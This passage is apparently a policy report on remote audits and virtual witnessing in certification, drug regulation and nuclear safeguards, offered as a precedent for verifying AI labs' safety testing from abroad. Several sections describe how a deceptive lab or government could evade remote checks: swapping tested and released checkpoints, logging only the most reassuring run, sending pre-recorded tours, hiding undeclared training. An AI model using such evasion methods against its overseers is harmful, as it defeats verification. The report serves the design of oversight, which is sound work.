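# Remote audits and virtual witnessing as a precedent for monitoring AI development from abroad

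## What do remote auditing and virtual witnessing mean, and what would they have to show about an AI lab?

Remote auditing means checking an organisation from a distance, through documents, video and data from instruments. Certification bodies, which vouch for companies' management systems, do part of their auditing this way, and medicines regulators use it for distant factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, receives data from cameras and sensors at sites its inspectors visit only occasionally. Remote auditing spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when inspectors could not travel.

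AI development may come to need something similar. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check that others do the same, because a state that holds back alone may fall behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other. It finds that most of the technical tools still need years of research, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

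That works if the inspectors can get in, but a government that regards its leading lab as a strategic asset may not want foreign officials walking around it. How much of an inspector's work could someone do from abroad? The *inspectorate* is the outside body that does the checking, whether a regulator, a treaty agency or a certifier. The *host* is the lab and the government on whose territory it works, taken together because either may have something to hide.

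### Audit, inspection and witnessing

Standards bodies distinguish remote auditing from virtual witnessing, though people use the terms more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. The useful difference is what an outsider can justifiably conclude from each.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by two international standards organisations, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets stated requirements. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) add that the process should be systematic, independent and documented, and that audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information. Auditors work from samples because, as the 2018 edition of the guidelines explained, an audit has limited time and resources. An auditor who reads 20 of a lab's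 200 test reports can conclude that the lab has a testing procedure and that those 20 reports are consistent with it. The auditor can only infer whether the other 180 are consistent too, and that inference is sound only if the host could not predict or steer which reports were chosen.

ISO/IEC define inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, where the inspector has to use professional judgement, to general ones. An inspector in a data centre can conclude, for example, that a hall holds a certain number of chips of a certain type that day. A note to the definition allows indirect observation, including measurements and the output of instruments, so the inspector does not have to be in the hall. NIST's *inspection*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute, reproduces this note from the 2026 standard for inspection bodies. Reading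 a power meter remotely from another country can therefore count as inspection, provided the reading really comes from that meter.

Witnessing is narrower than auditing. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019), a rulebook for the organisations that oversee certifiers, describes it as observing an audit without interfering, either at the client's premises or electronically if the audit is remote. The witness may not question the client directly or offer opinions during the audit, and normally watches all of it. The word has a closely related meaning in offshore engineering, where a rule quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Witnessing* has a surveyor attend tests or measurements and verify that they follow the agreed procedure. A witness can conclude that a test took place in a particular way while they watched, but not what happened the day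 before or after.

IAF also distinguishes witnessing from file review, in which the outsider reads the records afterwards to check whether the procedures were followed. For an AI lab, watching it run a safety test is witnessing, and reading its report of the test is file review, which leaves the outsider dependent on whoever wrote the report. A recording that the lab makes and sends a week later falls awkwardly between the two.

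Any of these activities can happen at a distance. ISO defines a remote auditing method as any method of conducting audit activities from somewhere other than the auditee's location. A *remote audit* uses only these methods, while a *blended audit* combines them with time on site. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), the technical specification on these methods, states that they are not intended to replace on-site ones. But it does allow for "virtual locations", where people work in an online environment regardless of where they are. An AI lab is largely a virtual location. An engineer can start a training run from a laptop, and a visitor standing behind the engineer would see a screen. An auditor probably learns less from being on site at a lab than at a pill factory, except when inspecting the chips themselves.

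### Where "virtual witnessing" comes from

The phrase "virtual witnessing" comes from the history of science. In 1658–59, Robert Hooke and an instrument maker built Robert Boyle an air pump, which drew the air out of a glass vessel so that he could experiment inside it. Boyle held that a result only one person had seen did not yet count as a fact, but pumps were expensive and prone to leaks, only a handful existed in the 1660s, and he admitted that other people rarely managed to repeat his trials. He could perform trials before an audience, but that reached only the people in the room. He therefore also wrote very long, detailed reports, with engravings of the actual pump and accounts of failed trials, so that distant readers could picture the scene and vouch for it almost as if they had been present. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, named this technique virtual witnessing. Shapin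 and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, describe such writing as one of three "technologies" that turned a private experience into an accepted fact, along with the pump itself and the experimenters' social conventions. This report uses the phrase more broadly, to mean observing an activity or a test through a record or a transmission instead of being in the room.

### Three channels, and the tools that protect them

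An inspectorate abroad could watch an AI lab through three main channels. *Read-only access* is an account that lets an outsider view, but not change, the host's systems and records, such as the dashboards that track a training run or the folder where test results are saved. A *live feed* is video or sensor data that reaches the inspectorate as events happen. A *tamper-evident log* is a record built so that an outsider can detect whether an entry was later deleted or altered. Read-only access suits auditing because the outsider can choose what to open. A live feed comes closest to witnessing. A tamper-evident log supports file review and gives some protection against a host that rewrites the file.

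Much of that protection comes from two pieces of ordinary cryptography. One is a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can compute its hash using a public formula, and one common formula turns a file of any size, even a terabyte, into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, or to recover an AI model from it. A lab can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file in May and keep the file itself. If someone both sides trust recomputes the hash in June and gets the same string, the file is the same one. But if the host alone computed the hash in May, the inspectorate has only the host's word for which file it came from.

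A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. A camera with its own key could sign every image it takes. Signatures are reliable only while the private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would sign reports of their own location, and warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the location. A signature also doesn't show that a statement is true. If a lab signs a false test report, the signature will still be valid, and the inspectorate's only gain is that the lab can't easily disown the report later.

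### What happens in a training run

The core of a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, its weights. Developers produce them by assembling data (text, images, computer code), writing a training program and running it on specialised chips. For scale, Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. The training program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. It periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, so that developers can resume after a crash and compare versions.

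The long first phase gives a model broad abilities but little restraint. Further rounds of training make it useful as an assistant. These include safety training, in which developers use examples and feedback to teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. Before release, the lab runs safety tests, such as question sets that measure how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Each round of training produces new checkpoints, and training can continue while testers are still examining an older one. Finally, the lab picks a version, may compress it to make it cheaper to run, adds standing instructions and filters, and releases it.

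### The claim to check

A lab might have to show, for example, that before release it ran a named set of safety tests on the same model that it later released. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that would require such testing. Developers would have to test future frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to unmanageable risk, the developer would have to fix the problem, and demonstrate the fix with further tests, before releasing the model at scale.

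ISO/IEC calls this verification, which means confirming that a claim about past events is true. It uses "validation" for checking whether a claim about a future use is plausible. The quality of the tests is a separate and serious problem. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages. A foreign government may learn little about how a model will behave from a perfectly verified test, but it learns even less from an unverified one.

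The claim has several parts. The lab must have run all of the named tests, in the agreed form, on a particular checkpoint, and reported the results unaltered. The model that the public uses must be that same checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties is making sure the correct model is evaluated, and they propose confirming that the code and weights are the same in testing and deployment. Comparing hashes is an easy way to check this, but it isn't decisive. Compressing a model changes its hash even when its behaviour barely changes. A lab could also release exactly the weights it tested but remove the filters around them, and the product would then behave quite differently even though the hash was the same.

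Safety training is harder to verify than a test because it can run for weeks. To show that a lab carried it out, the inspectorate would need to link each checkpoint to the next and know what data and code the lab used to get from one to the other.

Checking the named model also cannot show whether the lab is running others. Baker and colleagues split verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. A lab might test and release one model as agreed while running an untested one in a building it has not disclosed.

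### Four properties of good evidence

For a remote record to support the claim about testing, it needs four properties.

- It needs an authentic source, meaning that the data came from the device or system it is supposed to have come from. Boyle faced an early version of this problem. His results depended on a pump that did not leak, and Shapin and Schaffer note that his critics, Thomas Hobbes above all, attacked the seals. At an AI lab the equivalent might be a power meter wired to the wrong rack, or a dashboard that displays a copy of the real system.
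- Its content must be unaltered. Hashes and signatures are strong here, but only from the moment someone applies them. They do nothing about a result that the host changed beforehand.
- The time must be correct. A genuine recording of last month's test, replayed today, has an authentic source and unaltered content and is still misleading. A hash that the inspectorate received on 3 May shows that the file existed by 3 May, and leaves open how much older it is.
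- It must be complete, which means that the record contains everything relevant that happened, as well as only true entries.

Nuclear inspectors have a related idea called *continuity of knowledge*, which is an unbroken record of where monitored items have been and what people did with them. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* (2014) relates confidence in such a record to factors including surveillance, authentication of the information, and the time since the last measurement.

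Completeness looks like the hardest of the four to show. Suppose a lab runs the agreed tests five times, with small changes to the set-up, and logs only the run with the most reassuring score. Every entry in the log would be true, signed and correctly dated, but the log would omit the other four runs. Boyle reported his leaks and spoiled trials partly to reassure readers that he was not hiding inconvenient results of this kind. But as Shapin observes, no report can include every circumstance that might have affected an experiment, so the author always selects. For an AI lab, both sides would need to agree in advance on what the log must cover, such as every job that ran on certain machines between certain dates. Scher and Thiergart also describe an indirect approach, in which the lab accounts for its chips' working hours to show that too few are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

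### Hosts that make mistakes and hosts that deceive

Shapin reports that Boyle expected a witness to know the subject and to report it faithfully. A host can fall short on either. It might test the wrong checkpoint or lose a file by mistake, or it might do such things on purpose and arrange the evidence so that nobody notices.

Random sampling is more likely to catch carelessness than deliberate deception. If carelessness has spoiled 20 of a lab's 200 test reports, an auditor who draws 20 at random has about an 89% chance of picking at least one bad one. A deceptive host may need to falsify only one report, the one on the model it wants to release, and a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. If the host keeps the damning report out of the set, no sample can include it.

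The precedents were designed for different points on this range. Certification is mostly designed for clients that want their certificate and will accept some scrutiny to keep it; under IAF rules, a client that refuses to let the overseers watch an audit can lose the certificate. Nuclear inspectors have had to plan for worse since 1991, when they discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both put international AI agreements at the hard end, with well-resourced states that are determined to conceal violations. A video audit that catches a careless factory is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would catch a government that had months to prepare.

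## How did certification bodies come to audit without visiting, and what do they still go to see?

Customers often want proof that a supplier is well run, but few have time to check for themselves. A company can therefore hire a certification body to audit its management system, which is the set of policies and routines it uses to control things like product quality or information security. If the system meets the relevant ISO standard, the certification body issues a certificate. Its auditors then return for interim checks, called surveillance audits, and reassess the company before renewing the certificate.

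A certifier could be sloppy or too friendly, so an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks it by reading its files and sitting in on its audits as a witness. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran an arrangement in which teams of peers regularly evaluated each accreditation body, so that businesses anywhere could accept certificates from all the countries taking part (IAF, 2025). According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB, a successor organisation of that name took over the arrangement on 1 January 2026.

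This chain let people check distant companies long before auditors used video. A buyer in Germany can rely on a certificate for a factory in Vietnam without travelling there, because a nearby certifier visited the factory and other bodies vouch for the certifier. This delegation probably does more than video to make certification work across borders, but it transfers badly to AI. A local certifier and a local accreditation body both work under the host government's laws, so a government that wanted to hide what its leading lab was doing could pressure both. Foreign peers would probably not notice, because they evaluate the accreditation body and never see the lab.

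### The rules on remote work

Certifiers had rules for remote auditing before the pandemic. The main ones are in MD 4, a short IAF document on the use of information and communication technology. Its second edition, which IAF (2023) later reissued, applied from 4 July 2019.

When COVID-19 stopped travel, certifiers had to decide how much to rely on remote audits. IAF's *Impact of COVID-19* (2020), dated 21 February, referred them to guidance from 2011 on extraordinary events. In May, IAF (2020) told certifiers that they could postpone a recertification audit by up to six months if they could not visit or if remote methods could not fully replace a visit. They could renew a certificate only after a complete and effective audit, so a partial remote audit was not enough. IAF separately advised that if a closure delayed reassessment by more than twelve months, the certifier should complete as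 much of it as possible remotely, including watching production on live video. For at least the first year, IAF seems to have preferred a late visit to observing production by video. ISO (2020), which surveyed how organisations were coping, also listed postponed audits and extended certificates among the responses.

The aerospace industry went further. *List FAQ RMS* (2020), a set of answers from the Italian aerospace federation AIAD, allowed certifiers to do surveillance and recertification audits entirely remotely for calendar year 2020. A later notice from IAQG, the international group behind the aerospace certification scheme, relaxed the rules for fully remote audits further. Both documents presented the changes as a response to the emergency.

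The improvised practice then became permanent guidance. In July 2024 ISO/IEC published TS 17012, a technical specification on remote auditing methods. According to Houla, Kassou and Jeffries's *Publication of ISO/IEC TS 17012*, a working group of 70 experts drafted the specification and 97% of the participating members of ISO's committee approved it. In May 2026 ISO incorporated the specification's guidance into the new edition of ISO 19011, the general guidelines for auditing management systems.

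As of October 2026, the third edition of MD 4 is in force, and certifiers have had to follow it since 30 January 2026. IAF ceased operating four weeks before that date, but under its *GA Resolutions*, IAF documents remain valid unless they appear on a list of withdrawals, and MD 4 is not on it. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents* also still lists MD 4 among the rules for certifiers. MD 4 binds any accredited certifier that chooses to use remote tools, whereas TS 17012 and ISO 19011 only give advice.

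### A remote audit, step by step

Suppose a certifier wants to audit a maker of hospital beds by video. The rough outline of the audit below is pieced together from MD 4, TS 17012 and the UKAS guidance on blended audits (UKAS, 2021).

1. The certifier assesses the risks. It considers what it knows of the company from earlier audits, and whether remote methods could meet the audit's objectives. ISO/IEC advise against these methods if they pose an unacceptable threat to the audit's effectiveness. The company must agree to their use, and to the arrangements for security and confidentiality.
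2. Both sides check their equipment. The certifier needs to know that the picture will be detailed enough for the purpose, for instance to read a calibration label. They also agree what to do if the connection fails.
3. The auditors read the company's procedures and records, either alone through remote access or together with an employee who shares a screen. If the records are on paper, someone has to scan them first, and ISO/IEC warn that the lost time can prevent the auditors from getting through everything.
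4. After an opening meeting by video, the auditors interview managers and workers, and compare their answers with the records.
5. An employee carries a phone or camera through the factory while the auditors say where to go and what to show.
6. In a closing meeting, the auditors present their findings, including any *nonconformities*, which are failures to meet a requirement. Their report must state how far they relied on remote technology and how well it worked.

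The tour is probably the weakest step of a remote audit. ISO/IEC warn that remote methods can spoil an audit because auditors may be unable to sample at random, cannot smell anything or feel vibration, heat or humidity, and may not see parts of a process. An auditor on site can turn down an unplanned corridor or stop a passing worker. On video, the auditor can ask the guide to do this, but the guide can say that the signal is poor in that part of the building, and the auditor cannot easily check.

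The same problem can arise when an auditor reviews documents at an AI lab. If a lab employee shares a screen and opens test reports on request, the employee controls what appears and has time to think before each click. Giving the auditor a read-only account would remove some of that control, but the lab would still decide which folders the account can reach.

Remote methods also have advantages that would carry over to monitoring AI. A technical expert can join for an hour without losing two days to travel, and auditors can arrange a session at short notice or follow one process across several sites at once. Saving experts' travel time could matter a great deal for AI, because few people can both read training code and work for an inspectorate.

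### What certifiers still go to see

UKAS lets certifiers consider a wide range of activities for remote work, including interviews, reviews of files and procedures, opening and closing meetings, reviews of the client's location and even the witnessing of activities. Its main safeguard is a limit on how much of the audit is remote. The certifier rates the client as high, medium or low risk, and the remote share of the main initial audit should not normally exceed 25%, 33% or 50% respectively. The same limits apply to the reassessment. Certifiers can exceed them, but must justify doing so with evidence.

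UKAS also sets when in the certification cycle visits must happen. The initial audit and recertification must both include time on site. The first surveillance audit after certification should keep the same split between on-site and remote work as the main initial audit. A later one can be fully remote, but the audit after it must then be physical or blended. So a certifier that checks a client entirely by video this year has been on site before and will go back. It already knows the building and can compare the client's answers with earlier ones. The inspectorate of a new AI agreement would have no such history with a lab. If it copied the certifiers, it would start with visits and move to remote checks once it had built up that history.

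Rules for particular subjects are sometimes stricter. For occupational health and safety, an answer from IAF cites a 2019 rule that limited remote auditing to reading documents and interviewing people, and did not let auditors check remotely how a company controlled its processes and safety risks. The restriction makes sense because workers in a hurry may ignore even an excellent written procedure for locking a machine before cleaning it. AI labs could have the same problem with a testing policy, although a skipped safety test, unlike a skipped lock, may leave traces in a computer log.

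Under the 2015 standard for information security audits that UKAS summarises, a certifier that wanted to do more than 30% of the planned on-site time remotely had to justify its plan and get specific approval from the accreditation body, even though much of the evidence is on computers. The caution may partly reflect the video tools of 2015. It may also be because information security depends on physical things, such as who can walk into a server room. MD 4's version of the virtual location, the "virtual site", similarly excludes processes that need a physical setting, such as manufacturing, warehousing and physical testing laboratories. By that test, installing and repairing an AI lab's chips would not qualify.

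Certifiers also kept auditing food businesses in person. IAF's *Remote Auditing Activities for Accredited Food Safety Certification* (2020), written by a task force in the first months of the pandemic, gives examples of activities suitable for remote audit. But the organisations that own certification schemes can set tighter limits, and UKAS's *Technical bulletin remote auditing for food and related scopes* notes that some owners of food and farm schemes restricted remote tools even during the pandemic. This is probably because smell, temperature and humidity matter a great deal in a food plant, and video conveys none of them. The restrictions also prevented UKAS from witnessing those audits remotely, so it planned to review the files afterwards wherever possible to continue evaluating the certifiers' competence.

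Aerospace schemes allowed some remote work before the emergency. According to AIAD, a certifier could already do the first stage of an initial audit remotely for companies that distribute aerospace parts.

According to UKAS, a certificate does not have to show whether the audit was physical, blended or remote. The certifier's report does show this, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how much of the factory an auditor has seen. A government that relied on a foreign lab's safety certificate would need the report as well.

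### Do remote audits find the same problems?

In August 2021 IAF, ISO and ILAC, which was IAF's counterpart for laboratories, surveyed people who had carried out or undergone remote audits and similar assessments. The survey drew 4,320 responses, though more than 600 came from people with no experience of a remote audit (Food Safety News, *Survey supports continued use of remote option for audits*, 2021). Of the 3,709 who answered a question about satisfaction, 70.7% were satisfied, 25.6% somewhat satisfied and 3.7% dissatisfied (IAF, ILAC and ISO, 2021). According to RWS Magazine, 80% of 1,258 respondents agreed that remote procedures give the same confidence as on-site ones, and 79% wanted to continue or increase their use.

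These figures are weak evidence that remote audits work. The survey measured opinions, and a company might be very satisfied with a remote audit because the auditors missed something. The group of 1,258 probably consisted of auditors, because the same number of people answered a question about their experience of carrying out remote audits. Auditors had spent a year working this way and had reason to believe that their work was sound. In 2021 the realistic alternative to a remote audit was often no audit, which made people easier to satisfy.

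To compare remote and in-person audits, two teams could audit the same site in the same week, one in person and one by video, without talking to each other, and then compare the nonconformities they found. The type of finding would matter as much as the number. A remote team might find the same missing signatures and outdated procedures as the in-person team but overlook a blocked fire exit, and the totals could still be close. The comparison would not show what both teams missed unless someone planted faults in advance and checked which ones each team found.

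An inspectorate for AI could run such a trial fairly cheaply with a cooperative lab. The lab would delete the record of one test run, or swap one checkpoint for another, and the remote auditors would try to detect the change. Their success rate would be more informative than a survey of their confidence. It would still overestimate how well they would do against a hostile host, which would have more time to prepare than a volunteer.

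### Watching a supplier's checks from another country

Nuclear power plants provide an industrial case closer to virtual witnessing. Before a plant accepts certain critical parts, a representative of the operator visits the supplier's factory to check that the parts meet the required standards. The industry calls this source verification. In 2020 travel restrictions and stay-at-home orders prevented US operators from doing this for some parts. World Nuclear News' *Pandemic drives plant operators to employ remote checks* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, quickly assembled experts to write guidance on doing it remotely. The guidance gives criteria for deciding which parts are eligible, then a procedure for verifying them. The operator's inspector might watch a pressure test over a video link. In July 2020 the US nuclear regulator was still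 reviewing the industry's guidance and had not formally approved it.

Source verification resembles the AI problem more closely than a management audit does, because it concerns whether a particular object passed. For an AI lab, that object would be a checkpoint. The person watching also has a strong motive to find faults, since the operator has to run a reactor with the part.

But a plant operator eventually receives the part, and can then measure it again, check the serial number and send it back if something is wrong. An AI inspectorate abroad would normally receive, at most, a hash of the model, so it could not repeat the test at home. It would depend much more on the video and on whatever tied the video to the right checkpoint.

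World Nuclear News also describes a government's remote inspection. Over three days in April 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator examined the main contractor for a planned power plant, a subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom. The regulator said it was able to assess the contractor's project and quality management and confirm whether the contractor was following national requirements. This is encouraging because a state-owned foreign group resembles an AI host more than a maker of hospital beds does. However, the inspection concerned management processes, and the contractor needed the regulator's goodwill to build its plant. Rosatom's head of quality management called remote inspections "invaluable", though he spoke for the inspected side. He also said the legal treatment of their results would have to change. A treaty inspectorate would need to settle that treatment before it accused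 anyone of a violation.

### When the audited company is the client

In certification, the company under audit chooses and pays its certifier. It normally wants the certificate, because customers ask for it, so it helps the remote audit run smoothly. It tests the video link, scans its paper records and walks the camera to wherever the auditor asks. If it is slow to cooperate, it risks delaying a certificate it has already paid for.

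The arrangement also has a weakness, since a certifier that is too strict may lose business to a more relaxed one. Accreditation is partly a remedy for this. UKAS also guards against a smaller loophole by requiring a client's new certifier to base its plan of remote and on-site work on the old one's. Otherwise a client could have a fully remote surveillance audit, switch certifiers, and have another.

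Consent matters even more for the comparison with AI. Under MD 4, a certifier can use remote tools only if the client agrees, and otherwise has to use other methods. UKAS has the certifier audit fully on site if the client does not want a blended audit. A visit is therefore the fallback when remote auditing is unsuitable or unwelcome. But with a foreign AI lab, the host might accept remote monitoring precisely to keep visitors out. If the link failed, or the auditors saw something suspicious on it, they could not visit unless the agreement gave them the right to.

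A certifier can also refuse the certificate, and the company then loses customers. A foreign inspectorate has no such leverage over a government that never wanted a certificate, unless other governments have agreed beforehand how they will respond if it withholds one.

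## What did medicines regulators find when they inspected factories by video?

Medicines regulators, unlike certifiers, can insist on a visit. A company that sells drugs in the United States has to let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect the factories that make them, and the FDA can stop imports from a foreign factory if it finds serious problems. It inspects factories before it approves some drugs, from time to time once a drug is on sale, and when it suspects a problem. In September 2023, 58% of the factories registered to make drugs for the US market were overseas.

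In March 2020 FDA stopped nearly all of these visits. Denigan-Macauley (2021), in *Drug Safety*, testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, that FDA made three foreign inspections between the pause and the end of the fiscal year in September, one each in Canada, Germany and India. It had made more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. The following fiscal year was even worse, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024).

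| Fiscal year (October to September) | All foreign inspections | India | China | Inspections in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 305 | 167 | 694 |
| 2020 | 374 | 155 | 30 | 376 |
| 2021 | 59 | 9 | 25 | 306 |
| 2022 | 276 | 83 | 17 | 487 |
| 2023 | 621 | 212 | 90 | 444 |

FDA began to resume normal foreign inspections in March 2022. It made 621 in fiscal 2023, still 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019, and blamed a shortage of investigators.

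Meanwhile, FDA used three substitutes for visits. It read other regulators' inspection reports, asked factories for records, and held what it calls *remote interactive evaluations*, which include live video. Records reviews were far more common than remote interactive evaluations. FDA made nearly 600 of them in fiscal 2021 to gather information that an inspection would normally provide, and the number fell as visits resumed. Before the pandemic, it had used the method for only about ten factories, in places with travel warnings. GAO counted nine remote interactive evaluations of drug factories in fiscal 2021 to 2023 combined. All nine were abroad and concerned a product awaiting approval or emergency authorisation. The factories therefore had a reason to cooperate, so FDA's experience provides very little evidence of how video works when a factory is reluctant.

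### Relying on another country's inspectors

Foreign regulators' inspection reports were the substitute for FDA's own inspections that lasted best. Since 2012, US law has allowed FDA to sign mutual recognition agreements, which let it accept a foreign regulator's reports once it has established that the regulator can inspect to US requirements. FDA has agreements covering the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. According to GAO, these reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023.

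These reports covered factories in the European regulators' own countries. In March 2020 FDA also began to accept their reports on factories elsewhere, such as in India and China. It did so about 30 times in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five times in fiscal 2023, because the Europeans had cut their travel and had fewer reports to share. Relying on shared reports still requires some regulator to make the visit, and in a pandemic every regulator may stop travelling at once.

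A report can also cover the wrong production line or building. FDA officials said that factories in India and China are more likely than European ones to have separate lines or buildings for the US and European markets, so a European inspector may never see the line that supplies American patients. An AI lab could likewise sell different versions of a model in different countries and not test them all the same way, so a report written for one government might be of little use to another.

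FDA has no mutual recognition agreement with India or China, although the two countries have nearly 40% of the foreign factories on its list. Officials told GAO that the capacity and maturity of the two countries' regulators were obstacles to an agreement. If rival countries signed an AI agreement, a report from the regulator in a lab's home country would be as doubtful as one from a local certifier.

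### What a remote evaluation involves

FDA's final guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (June 2025), uses "remote regulatory assessment" for any examination of a site or its records that the agency conducts entirely remotely to check compliance. The term covers both records reviews and interactive evaluations.

To begin an interactive evaluation, FDA asks for the factory's consent, explaining what it wants to examine and that the factory may refuse. It usually offers to discuss the schedule, equipment and handling of records first. The factory then sends documents, such as test results, equipment records and written procedures. FDA staff question employees by video and look through databases while someone at the factory shares a screen. An employee can also carry a camera through the plant so FDA can watch people weigh ingredients, clean equipment or work in a sterile area.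 If the picture is too poor, FDA can end the session and consider an inspection instead.

At the end of a video evaluation, FDA may hold a closing meeting and hand over a written list of possible violations. It generally doesn't record the video sessions, though it can ask for copies of any records it saw on screen. An AI inspectorate would probably want recordings, because its staff's notes from a video call would persuade few people if it accused a government of cheating.

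### What FDA can demand

FDA's compulsory remote powers mostly cover records. A 2012 law let it demand records from drug factories before an inspection or instead of one. In 2022 Congress extended this power to makers of medical devices and to sites involved in research that FDA oversees. Certain food importers must also send records on request. FDA may, for example, give a factory 15 days to reply, or 30 if FDA wants the records translated, and a factory that refuses may be breaking the law.

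A factory can decline a live video tour or withdraw partway through, and FDA will not take enforcement action for that reason alone. But if FDA cannot travel and the factory declines a video tour, the agency may take longer to decide on a drug the factory is due to make.

FDA doesn't generally call remote assessments inspections, because in US law an inspection usually involves FDA officers physically entering the premises. The agency therefore doesn't issue its usual notice of inspection for a remote assessment, or a Form 483, the official list of what investigators observed. If a visit follows, investigators have to confirm their remote observations before they can put them on the form. The one exception is for food importers, whose compliance FDA judges from records anyway, so a records request functions as an inspection.

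Because of this legal distinction, GAO explains, FDA can take regulatory action if, for example, a factory refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a piece of equipment, but not if it refuses to turn the camera towards the same equipment during a video tour. The distinction also slowed the records reviews. Industry groups and several investigators thought a phone call would clear up many misunderstandings about which documents FDA wanted. But a call would turn a compulsory records review into a voluntary evaluation, which the factory could decline, so investigators hesitated to suggest one. In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, FDA asked for the power to make interactive evaluations compulsory, but its 2025 guidance still treats them as voluntary.

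An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake. If it gave the inspectorate a right to a lab's files but made live questioning voluntary, the lab could refuse questioning just when its files looked odd. FDA's approach to read-only access is more promising, because the agency says it may request such access in compulsory as well as voluntary assessments, where its legal powers allow. It may also ask an employee to walk its staff through a database or run queries.

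### What inspectors could check from a distance

Other regulators used video more widely than FDA did. *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021), from the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), pools what they learned in 2020 and 2021. GCP refers to the rules for clinical trials and GMP to those for manufacturing. The paper draws on discussions among regulators who described their experience as relatively limited. Its findings are professional judgements, so we can't use them to estimate what share of faults a remote inspection would miss.

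Documents and databases were the easiest to check. Inspectors could examine the electronic systems that hold trial records, and they generally saw the same documents as they would have on site. The simplest premises to inspect were "virtual" ones, such as the office of an importer that contracts out all its physical work. Sites that only do outer packaging were also fairly easy to observe.

Remote inspection was harder when the inspector had to watch people work. According to ICMRA, following up on an earlier fault remotely is very simple if the inspector only needs to verify records in the factory's quality system. It is highly complex if the factory has promised to improve its handling of sterile products, because the inspector has to see how workers behave. Similarly, an AI lab's promise to keep better test records would be easy to check remotely, but it would be harder to check a promise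 that its staff will take worrying test results more seriously.

Factories that make sterile products and those that handle very potent drugs on shared equipment were among the hardest to inspect by video, and often needed a visit as well. In clinical research, regulators did not always think they could remotely check who had handled each sample or witness procedures such as giving a patient a dose. Paper records were an obstacle here too.

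Working through a camera made simple checks slow. An inspector on site can glance up and notice a damaged ceiling, but a remote one has to tell the person with the camera where to point it. Inspectors found it hard to discuss a complicated layout of pipes when they couldn't point at one. Signals failed in some metal cold rooms and rooms full of instruments. Inspectors also couldn't listen properly for alarms and unusual machine noise. Thinking back to ordinary visits, they wondered which features of a building's design they would have missed on video.

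Members of the group considered pre-recorded tours only in exceptional circumstances, and not for high-risk activities where the inspector could not verify that the facility was suitable. That caution seems right for AI too, because a lab could record a safety test several times and choose which recording to send.

### Interviews, delays and the person at the keyboard

ICMRA found remote interviews less effective. Inspectors had more trouble spotting nervous or evasive behaviour, and employees had time to prepare their answers, so it was harder to tell whether they knew their own procedures. Other people might also be listening out of view, and someone might be censoring the replies.

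Delays caused a similar worry about documents. When a file took a long time to arrive, inspectors could not be sure where it had come from or whether anyone had tampered with it. In a paper archive, the delay might just mean that the right folder was in another building. An AI lab has less excuse for a delay, and its files are easier to alter than paper. If the inspectorate already held a hash of the file, it could detect a change, but no such check exists for an interview.

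The regulators expected direct access to documents, whether on site or remotely. Companies were sometimes nervous about giving remote access, and offered to have an employee operate the system while the inspector gave directions. ICMRA thought this acceptable if it did not harm the inspection, although it could be time-consuming. In clinical research, confidentiality rules prevented remote access to some systems belonging to contractors or trial sponsors, because those systems also contained information about other organisations. An AI lab that rents its computing from a cloud company could object to remote access on the same grounds, sometimes with good reason.

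Some regulators found ways to depend less on the host. A few bought the software that drug companies use to analyse laboratory measurements, so that they could review the data themselves. This seems like a good approach for AI. An inspectorate that received the raw output of a safety test could score it with its own tools and check whether the result matched the one the lab reported. It would still need some assurance that the output came from the right model.

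In other cases, government officials already based locally carried the camera through the factory while inspectors guided them remotely. The company had to agree, the officials checked only the physical premises, and some regulators could not use the method because of legal or other concerns. However, the company did not control the camera. Embassy staff might do the same at a foreign data centre, with an expert at home telling them which rack to open.

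### Europe's rules, and where regulators disagree

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the oversight of many medicines in the European Union, calls remote inspection a "distant assessment". Its *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (2024) covers factories, distributors and blood establishments. When inspectors can travel, they may use distant assessments for sites with limited activities and a good record. Examples are assessments of importers that never physically handle the medicine, assessments of laboratories that perform only a few types of analysis, and checks that a company has made the corrections it promised. When travel is impossible, inspectors may also have to assess complex factories remotely, including those that make sterile products.

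Several of the rules limit how long a site can go without a visit:

- EMA advises against using a distant assessment for two inspections in a row.
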